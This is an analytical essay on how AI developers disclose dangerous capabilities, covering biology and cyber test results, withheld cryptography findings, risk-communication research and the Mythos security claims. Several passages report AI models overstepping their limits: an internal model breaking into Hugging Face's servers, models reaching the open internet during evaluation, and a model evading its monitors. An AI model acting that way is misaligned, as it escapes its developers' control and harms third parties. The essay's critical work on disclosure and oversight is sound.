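Published test results, as well as leaks, provide evidence of understatement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by 2025. The companies cited these results to show that their models' capabilities weren't too dangerous. He found that the results mostly didn't support that conclusion, or that the companies hadn't explained why they did.

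His criticism of OpenAI's biology tests illustrates the problem. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help in making known biological threats, which meant they had not yet reached the level it classed as high-risk. It reported its o3 model's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

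Concluding that a model that matches experts on written tests cannot yet meaningfully help a novice requires another premise. Laboratory work may depend on manual skill that no text can teach, or novices may not know which questions to ask. But OpenAI didn't give its reason or name a result that would have changed its conclusion.

An experiment could have supplied the missing step. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure using only the internet, and another 50 use both the internet and the model. If 10 succeed in the first group and 12 in the second, there is little sign that the model helped. If 30 succeed in the second group, it helped a great deal. A company that had said beforehand that it would treat a doubling of the success rate as dangerous could then cite the result, and readers could check its reasoning.

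Stein-Perlman's other complaint was weak elicitation, meaning testers didn't try hard enough to draw out what a model could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its Sonnet 3.6 model and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model (0.30) was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models (0.03). Google DeepMind once raised its score on a test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples because outsiders couldn't see enough to do a systematic comparison.

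None of this shows that the models were dangerous. When other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%, and Stein-Perlman still didn't think the model had dangerous abilities. But Meta had understated the danger, because it used a poor test to rule it out.

The 2026 system cards fix some of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra treats its results as a lower bound and gives an expert baseline for the biology questions, but readers also need to know what score would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 answers one of Stein-Perlman's complaints by stating that its conclusion about replacing researchers rests mainly on staff's experience of using the model, but outsiders can't repeat that experience.

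In a larger change, developers now sometimes concede that a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. It later said that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful of these capabilities at first. That is much franker than "on the cusp", and it moves the argument from what the model can do to whether the restrictions work. Anthropic said the same month that it needn't pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. To judge that claim, readers need to know how the safeguards performed against serious attempts to break them.

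### How OpenAI's leaders changed their tone

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. He also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In August 2026 he wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. In November Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had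 published in a while.

A change in his audience is the better explanation for why Altman softened in 2025. Leaders in Washington were receptive to talk of safety in 2023, but by 2025 those in power mostly wanted to hear about beating China. The evidence of danger can't explain the change, because models had become far more capable since 2023, and OpenAI itself said that spring that its models were close to helping novices with biological weapons. However, opposing a licence requirement is a policy position, not a claim about danger. Altman could have believed that the risk was growing and that licences would make it worse by handing the lead to a less careful country.

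Either the evidence or the audience could explain the more worried tone in 2026. OpenAI had a model whose cyber capabilities it couldn't put an upper limit on, and it also faced a frightened public. The timing makes evidence the more likely explanation. Altman wrote the August post three weeks before Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress, and OpenAI was slowing a valuable release while it prepared to sell shares. His November endorsement of limits is weaker evidence because he gave up nothing by making it.

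If politicians lose interest in AI safety again while the models keep improving, the two explanations will predict different things. If Altman's tone follows the evidence, he should sound at least as worried as he does now.

### The cryptography findings

Developers can defend some of their silence, and their best case comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models.

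The companies said the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and weren't "an immediate threat to the public". The flaws didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had reported the flaws promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

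Publishing an attack on an encryption method before people have replaced it would let anyone with the skill read other people's secrets. Even an attack that is impractical today matters, because some adversaries already store encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. Anthropic hadn't been secretive about cryptography in general. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic thus held back only when the risk was high, as a company concerned with security should.

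Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, gave the companies some support the day before their statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) favours caution about disclosing a discovery when engineers need time to assess and repair a flaw. But she opposes slowing research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. She has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

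Her argument also limits how long a company can reasonably stay silent. If adversaries may find the same flaw, they could be using it for as long as the company keeps it secret, while potential victims don't know they need to protect themselves quickly. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

The silence lasted for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the government since the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei's account is more alarming than the joint statement. The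 two are compatible if few others have both the methods and the computing power, but someone who read only the joint statement would probably get a milder picture than the NSA did.

Outsiders had no way to tell whether the labs were withholding encryption breakthroughs. On 28 November the mathematician Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that there was a reason to suspect they were not. A week later the labs confirmed that they had unpublished results.

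In between, the public got a confusing mix of urgent and reassuring messages. On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day it joined two other federal offices in denying any "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Tsai (2026) collected reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of encryption methods, were probably broken or badly weakened. Bitcoin plunged, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, and a US official eventually assured people that they didn't need to hoard food.

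In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) blames the wild speculation on the lack of detail. Even after the joint statement, neither the companies nor the US government had said which standards were affected, or whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely. If Valsorda guessed right, withholding the method's name no longer kept it from competent attackers but still left ordinary system owners unsure what to fix first.

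The companies' plans may be more informative than how they describe the problem. They said they would finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, though they had previously expected the move to take several years. The new schedule is expensive and suggests that they consider the problem serious but don't expect a disaster this month.

### Telling security from image

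An attacker mostly needs the method, while the public mostly needs to know that a problem exists and how bad it is. A company worried about security can therefore disclose a finding and its seriousness while withholding the method, but a company worried about its image will want to hide both the finding and its seriousness. This difference suggests some questions to ask about any silence, applied here to the cryptography findings.

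| Question | The cryptography findings |
|---|---|
| Has the company said that the finding exists? | Yes, but months after telling the government and three days after the NSA's notice. |
| Has it said how serious the finding is, precisely enough for people to act? | Partly. It endorsed a faster upgrade but named no affected method. |
| Does a competent outsider know the details, and can that outsider contradict the company? | The NSA knows, but it helped decide what to say. |
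| Would each missing detail help an attacker? | The method would. The dates of discovery probably wouldn't help much. |
| Has the company said when it will publish the rest? | No. |

On the whole, the companies seem to have withheld information for security reasons. They told the government early, and the method is dangerous. A short delay before admitting the flaws exist is also defensible, because news that an attack is possible encourages others to look for it. The refusal to give discovery dates is harder to justify. A rival might learn from the dates how quickly a model found the flaws, but the dates would also show how long the companies waited before warning anyone else.

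The NSA is an awkward choice of outsider because, although it has the expertise, it also breaks codes and may prefer that some flaws stay secret. Soghoian (2026) raises that possibility in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, but gives no evidence that it happened here. He adds that, as he understands it, the independent experts who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose their access if they spoke. An outsider who can't speak protects the public less than one who can at least say whether the company's description is fair. That person would need time as well as access. Anybody can check an attack that runs in a few hours by running it, but specialists may need weeks to check a subtle mathematical shortcut.

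VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, telling a government agency isn't enough to pass the test, because the agency can also keep the information secret, for reasons different from the company's.

A company's silence raises more damaging questions when it concerns the company's control over its own models. Details of how to disable a monitoring system could help someone misuse a model, so a developer has grounds to withhold them. But a count of how often an internal model evaded its monitors, or an estimate of how many such attempts staff missed, would help an attacker very little. A developer can't plausibly cite security as its reason for withholding those numbers from the public, or from an evaluator who is free to comment.

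## The case for calm messages and the case for early, full disclosure

A developer that decides to publish what it knows still has to decide how to say it. Some people in the industry want companies to talk about AI calmly and concretely, because they think alarm itself does damage. Specialists in crisis communication mostly want companies to announce bad news early and in full, because they think people cope better with bad news than with learning later that someone hid it.

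Advocates of calm messages mostly object to predictions, such as AI ending humanity, while advocates of disclosure mostly object to silence about facts, such as a break-in that a company has known about for weeks. A company could satisfy both groups by reporting every incident and making no such predictions, unless the facts themselves are frightening.

### The harm that alarm might do

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has repeatedly argued for calm. In January 2026 he said that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world, which he called unhelpful to the public, the industry and governments (TechSpot). He also said that pessimism scares people away from investments that would make AI safer (Gizmodo, *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*). In May he argued that if warnings persuade graduates not to become software engineers, and the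 United States then needs more of them than ever, the warnings will have hurt people (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, 2026).

This is a serious worry because people can't tell from a vague warning what they should do. A student who hears that half of entry-level office jobs may disappear still has to choose a degree, and may choose a worse one. A legislator who hears that AI could kill everyone doesn't learn which of a dozen bills would help, and may vote for whichever looks toughest.

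Huang's evidence is thin, though. Data from the hiring site Indeed show rising demand for software engineers, and he estimates that AI has created more than half a million jobs in a few years. Those figures suggest that the warnings about jobs are wrong so far, but they don't show that the warnings led anyone to change their plans. To show that, he would need accounts from students who gave up computing and explained why.

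The claim that fear produces bad policy rests on similar evidence. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion in 2025. Maine later moved towards a statewide ban, and voters in Missouri voted out half a city council over a $6 billion project. In the same article, Sam Altman accuses Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and says doomerism hasn't helped. But people who have never heard an extinction warning can still oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, and people disagree about whether blocking one is bad policy.

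### Learning from released models

OpenAI proposes letting people use AI as an alternative to warning them about it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained the reasoning in 2023 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI generally smarter than humans). If companies released each more powerful system as they built it, people would experience the benefits and failures for themselves while the stakes were fairly low. Governments would have time to write rules, and developers would learn from mistakes before building the next system.

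Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added a reason. The company used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with lessons from each applying to the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that society needs to contend with each level of capability in turn. He said the company's 2019 worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced but had led OpenAI to this strategy.

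Developers can learn a lot from releasing a model because wide use exposes rare problems that testing is likely to miss. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million conversations. A developer that tests it on 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of never seeing the problem. If the public then has 100 million conversations with it, the problem will turn up about 100 times. In July 2026, after failures by an internal model led it to pause access, OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do.

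The argument works only if society can survive the 100 failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, makes roughly this objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait until developers know how to avoid that, rather than build it and learn as they go. OpenAI partly agrees. It said in 2023 that it would change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and Altman expects periods when developers must work with governments to solve serious problems before going further.

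Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that really wanted society to adapt gradually would wait for it to adapt before releasing the next model. Releases every four to six weeks leave legislatures little time to respond. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also disputes the company's account of its own history. He says GPT-2's release in stages was already gradual deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, GPT-2 doesn't show that caution and gradual release are rival strategies.

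The biggest weakness, on the question of what to tell the public, is that people learn only about the models they can use. The internal research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face never went on sale, so experience with ChatGPT would not have prepared anyone for it.

A calm forecast can also leave people unprepared. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expected daily life to feel surprisingly constant and AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. These two predictions may have honestly reflected OpenAI's evidence at the time, but they gave no hint that its own models would break into another company's servers that year.

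### Which messages move people

The best data on AI warnings come from people who want the public to be more worried. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead people to demand regulation. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

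Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They add that search data showed almost no interest in "AI extinction" even after the well-known 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, alongside news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

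People's wish to avoid thinking about death can't be the whole explanation, because stories about a teenager's suicide also remind them of death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues say such stories give the children theme much of its force. The lack of any personal connection is a better explanation.

The test has other limits. Forced choices only rank messages against each other, so one theme would have finished last even if all 18 messages had been very persuasive. With only three messages per theme, one weak message could also have pulled down existential risk, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Finally, people had to pick messages but didn't have to act on them. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, which counts against the paper's recommendation to use jobs to mobilise voters.

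Congress's quick reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation post about AI killing people also complicates the result. Perhaps extinction warnings do move people when they come from an insider who has just given up his job.

The paper also supports Huang less than it first seems to. It supports his view that talk of extinction achieves little, but the theme it favours most is job losses, and he called the prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous". Its evidence favours concrete messages, which need not be calm.

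### Why people should hear bad news early

*Fear of Fear* (2003), by the risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, is one of the fullest defences of frightening people about real dangers. Government clients kept asking how to prepare the public for terrorism or epidemics without scaring anybody. Sandman and Lanard answer that it can't be done, because anyone who understands a real danger will be afraid of it. They argue that this fear is useful since it makes people take precautions. By their reading of the research, moderate fear motivates people who weren't frightened enough, but more fear can backfire on people who are already terrified or in denial.

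They think most people adjust quickly, especially if leaders treat the fear as reasonable and give them something to do. When a mosquito-borne brain disease appeared in North Carolina, the state epidemiologist told reporters that "fear is appropriate", and the local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent. This is only one example, but officials should want people to respond this way. In a note added in 2005, they describe officials and experts who did the opposite. These officials and experts knew that the 2004 Asian tsunami might be coming but decided not to warn people, for fear of causing panic.

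Sandman and Lanard admit that alarming the public has drawbacks. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, people who avoided Chinese restaurants did little to protect themselves and harmed Chinatowns. Sandman and Lanard concede that it makes sense for officials to stay quiet if the risk is small or the public doesn't need to be involved. But they think it makes no sense for officials to want the public involved and not frightened.

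That concession matters a lot for AI, because the public has no equivalent of insect repellent to buy. When a company discloses a weakness in encryption, system owners can fix it, but most people who hear that a model has escaped its restrictions can only vote, complain or stop using the product. People who think experts can handle AI without public pressure therefore have good reason to prefer calm, while those who expect companies to cut corners without it have good reason to want disclosure.

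In their later list of 25 recommendations, Sandman and Lanard advise officials to "err on the alarming side", but this advice fits AI companies badly. A developer that followed it would overstate the danger and might profit from doing so. It could keep the useful part by publishing the whole range of its estimates and leading with the worst plausible one.

The World Health Organization (WHO) turned similar ideas into official advice after reviewing the research and asking outbreak experts from many countries to assess the results. WHO's *Outbreak communication guidelines* (2005) advises officials to announce an outbreak as early as possible, even if it is small and they know little about it. News gets out anyway, and the longer officials withhold it, the more frightening it seems, especially when an outsider reveals it. WHO accepts that early information will sometimes be wrong, so officials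 should say from the start that it may change. They may withhold some information, such as patients' names, if they say so and explain why. The guidelines don't cite the studies behind these conclusions, so they are more expert judgement than proof.

Lanard later suggested in Quartz's *Why governments shouldn't claim coronavirus is under control* that the public shouldn't be more scared or more calm than officials are. AI companies would fail this standard if Coxon's account of their executives is right.

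After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a legal duty to publish agent traces. These are records of what engineers asked an AI agent to do and what it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI staff had noticed models reaching the open internet in late May, and that on-call staff let the evaluation continue after another alert in June. Published traces would let outsiders check a company's account of such events and rely less on its honesty. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators, but those duties begin when a model goes on the market, so they may not have covered this incident.

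Raw traces could also contain stolen passwords and working attack methods, so any such law would need to let companies remove them. Ideally, an independent reviewer would check what they removed.

### How often people panic

Many people who withhold bad news say they are preventing panic. During the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's representatives hid how serious it was in order to "ease the level of panic and concern", as Clarke recounts in *Panic* (2002). But sociologists who study disasters have found very little panic, in the sense of fear so strong that people act recklessly and trample others to save themselves.

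Clarke goes through cases where you would expect panic. When a supper club in Kentucky caught fire in 1977, roughly 1,200 people were in its main room. They lined up calmly at the side exits until smoke and flames came in, when some screamed or pushed. The fire killed 165 people, and Clarke thinks fewer would have died if the crowd had felt urgency sooner. Researchers who studied German and Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no proper statistic.

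Later reviews mostly agree. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* adds that observers often call behaviour panic only afterwards, when they know things the people fleeing didn't. It also notes that in some evacuations people looked after themselves and failed to coordinate.

Expecting panic can put people in danger. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* gives the example of responders who try to keep order in a crowded hall by not giving a clear fire warning, which keeps people inside longer. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess argue that leaders can fear panic, cause it and panic themselves, citing examples such as the 2001 anthrax attacks. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is best read as a reason to pay as much attention to how leaders react as to how the public does.

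COVID-19 produced claims on both sides. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) points out that people in Wuhan, Milan and New York were frightened but didn't riot or loot. *The manifestation and causes of public panic* describes growing panic in China early in the outbreak, with much of the fear directed at people from Wuhan. It uses "panic" more loosely than Clarke does. It also reports that accurate official information came late, so the Chinese case can't show that candour causes panic.

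### Bank runs, laws and other reactions

This research covers people in immediate physical danger, usually with neighbours or colleagues beside them. AI announcements rarely put anyone in that position, and developers mostly fear other kinds of reactions.

A bank run can happen without anybody losing control. If a sound bank can raise only enough cash today to repay 30% of its deposits, a customer who expects others to withdraw more than that has good reason to get in line early, even if they think the bank is fine. News about broken encryption could start something similar. Clarke's article mentions bank runs only as something that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, worried about before the year 2000.

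This research also doesn't cover sudden political reactions. Clarke sets aside "moral panics", which are overreactions to things such as witches, drugs and sex. A rushed ban on AI would resemble those much more than a stampede. Disaster studies provide little evidence about how people respond to years of warnings. *Social movements and collective behavior* finds that the solidarity people show after a catastrophe usually fades within a few weeks and doesn't appear everywhere.

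Decades of evidence contradict an executive who hides a finding because "people would panic." There is much less evidence for or against hiding it because Congress might pass a bad law, and the labs' worst case in September 2026 was political.

### Questions that would divide the two views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much say the public should have over AI. The rest depends on how people actually respond to messages, which researchers can test:

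1. **Does reassurance calm people?** The case for calm needs messages meant to lower concern to do so, at least when they are true. Sandman and Lanard think that overconfident ones cost the speaker credibility and could even add to the fear.
2. **Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?** If it does, a developer has a reason to wait until it is sure. WHO's advice to announce early assumes that people will forgive a correction if the speaker told them to expect one.
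3. **Do warnings wear out?** If people stop listening after several warnings that no disaster follows, developers should save them for the worst dangers. Sandman and Lanard expect attention to drift to newer fears, but they think officials can win it back.

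## How past claims compare with what was found later

People who accuse AI developers of hype tend to cite the same few announcements. Three are documented well enough to check: OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a claim by OpenAI staff in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved open problems in mathematics.

### How to score an announcement

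Since an overstatement depends on the developer's evidence at the time, a fair score takes five steps:

1. Write down the exact words, who used them and when. A newspaper headline isn't the developer's claim.
2. Separate what the developer claimed about capability from what it claimed about danger.
3. List the evidence the developer had that day, including anything it left out.
4. Decide what an ordinary reader would take the words to mean, and compare that with the evidence. The claim may be overstated, understated, fair or impossible to score.
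5. Record separately what later checks found.

Later checks change the verdict only if they reveal something the developer already knew.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI described GPT-2's capabilities fairly when it announced the model in February 2019. GPT-2 could do little more than continue text a user gave it. OpenAI said the model wrote coherent paragraphs and could do some translation and question answering without training for those tasks. The most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was the best of ten tries, and OpenAI labelled it that way. OpenAI also said the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics.

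OpenAI warned that people could use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore published only a much smaller version at first, calling this an experiment and saying it wasn't sure the decision was right. Most retellings leave out that doubt. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) still describes GPT-2 as a system that its developer deemed too dangerous for the public.

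OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time so that researchers could study the risks of each and other people could prepare. The full model came out in November. By then two graduate students had trained their own model of the same size, so withholding the original no longer protected people from anyone determined to build a copy.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also shared its partners' findings. People in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

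That last finding was weaker than it sounds, because only the smaller versions had been available to the public. Still, Sam Altman has since called the worry misplaced, and the warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm. The warning wasn't an overstatement, because OpenAI described what people might do with the model and admitted its uncertainty. OpenAI had good evidence that the model could write plausible text, but almost none about how much harm would follow.

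### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to sell it to the public. It gave access for defensive work to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that, when a user told it to, the model could find previously unknown flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws.

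Anthropic had a lot of evidence about Mythos's ability to write exploits. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues also reported that after several thousand scans of Linux, the model still hadn't managed to break in from outside, although it had found ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine.

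Most of the "thousands" of further flaws of high or critical severity that Mythos was said to have found had not been checked. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The claim of thousands was based on the assumption that the unreviewed reports would be as accurate.

Outsiders couldn't check most of this, because software maintainers hadn't yet fixed over 99% of the flaws and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some reports and exploits. Once it releases a document, anyone can compute the fingerprint and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the document is correct.

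Anthropic warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The same day, it published a system card concluding that catastrophic risks "remain low". The two statements are compatible, because the card's conclusion concerned chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and automated research. But they give very different impressions when read separately.

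### The objections in April

Gary Marcus doubted the scale of the threat from the start. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with restraint but argued that outsiders can't separate real concern from marketing without government oversight. He then objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had tested the model with "sandboxing" turned off, that open models could do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

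A sandbox is a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Marcus was right that the test behind the figure of 181 left out the sandbox, as Anthropic disclosed in a footnote. So those exploits would not have taken over a real user's machine by themselves. But Anthropic also reported a separate attack that got through a browser's sandbox and took control of the operating system, so the objection weakens the most striking number without refuting the wider claim.

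Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, meaning the share of reported flaws that aren't real. She added that the closed release kept independent experts from validating the claims. The missing false-positive rate mattered most, because a tool that reports 10,000 flaws, 9,000 of them imaginary, could waste more of a maintainer's time than it saves. Anthropic had said only that it had found no false positives among certain memory errors, which a separate program can confirm automatically.

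In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that progress was incremental, citing a benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He called this solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. The same scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Tests that a model has nearly mastered are a poor way to measure how far ahead it is.

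### What the UK government's testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

Each exercise tests one skill, but real attacks chain many steps together, so the institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

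The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, Scientific American reported. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings support the capability claim more than the danger claim, because economies and national security depend largely on networks with defenders.

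### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

The sharpest disagreement came from people who had their own software scanned with Mythos. curl is a data transfer program that runs on phones, cars and servers and has over twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, agreed to let someone with access to Mythos scan it. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that his team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing".

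Only one of the five curl reports was real. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%, so the result can't establish a general accuracy rate. But bad luck alone doesn't explain it. In May, Anthropic published reviews in which 90.6% of the serious flaws that Mythos reported in other software were real. If each curl report had independently had the same chance of being real, the probability of at most one being real would be about 1 in 2,800.

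Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

Both results can be true because the share of a tool's reports that are correct depends on how many flaws are left to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool detects 90% of the real flaws in any program and also raises four false alarms. In a program with 300 undiscovered flaws, it reports 270 real ones and four false ones, so over 98% of its reports are correct. In a program with one flaw left, the same tool will probably find that flaw and raise four false alarms, in which case only 20% of its reports are correct.

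curl was close to the second program. It has about 176,000 lines of code, a small fraction of Firefox's, and developers have rewritten the average line about four times. Other AI tools had also led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so they had already found the easier flaws. Mozilla had scanned Firefox with AI too, but it had started in earnest only in February, and Firefox offered far more code to search.

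The two teams also counted differently. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it produces certain kinds of memory error, and generally doesn't build an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the bug. Stenberg's team rejected anything that curl's documentation already covered. The curl report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as security flaws, almost none of which were false positives. Counting those would make Mythos look much more accurate on curl. The Firefox figure counts only bugs that developers fixed, so it can't provide the false-positive rate Khlaaf asked for.

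It is also hard to tell how much of the Firefox result was due to Mythos. The 271 fixes were more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had produced for an earlier version, but Mozilla credits its own improved methods as well as better models, and over 100 people contributed code. The advantage over elite human researchers was speed. Mozilla said it had seen no bug that such a researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

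### How many of the flaws were serious

As more people reviewed the model's findings in other software, their view of its severity ratings worsened.

| When | Who judged | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic's contractors, on 198 reports | They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. |
| May 2026 | Mostly independent security firms, on 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were high or critical. |
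| About five months after launch | Software maintainers, on flaws that both they and Claude had rated | Maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. Claude had rated 91.5% that way. |

The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the last row comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The groups reviewed different sets of flaws, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may prefer to think its flaws are minor.

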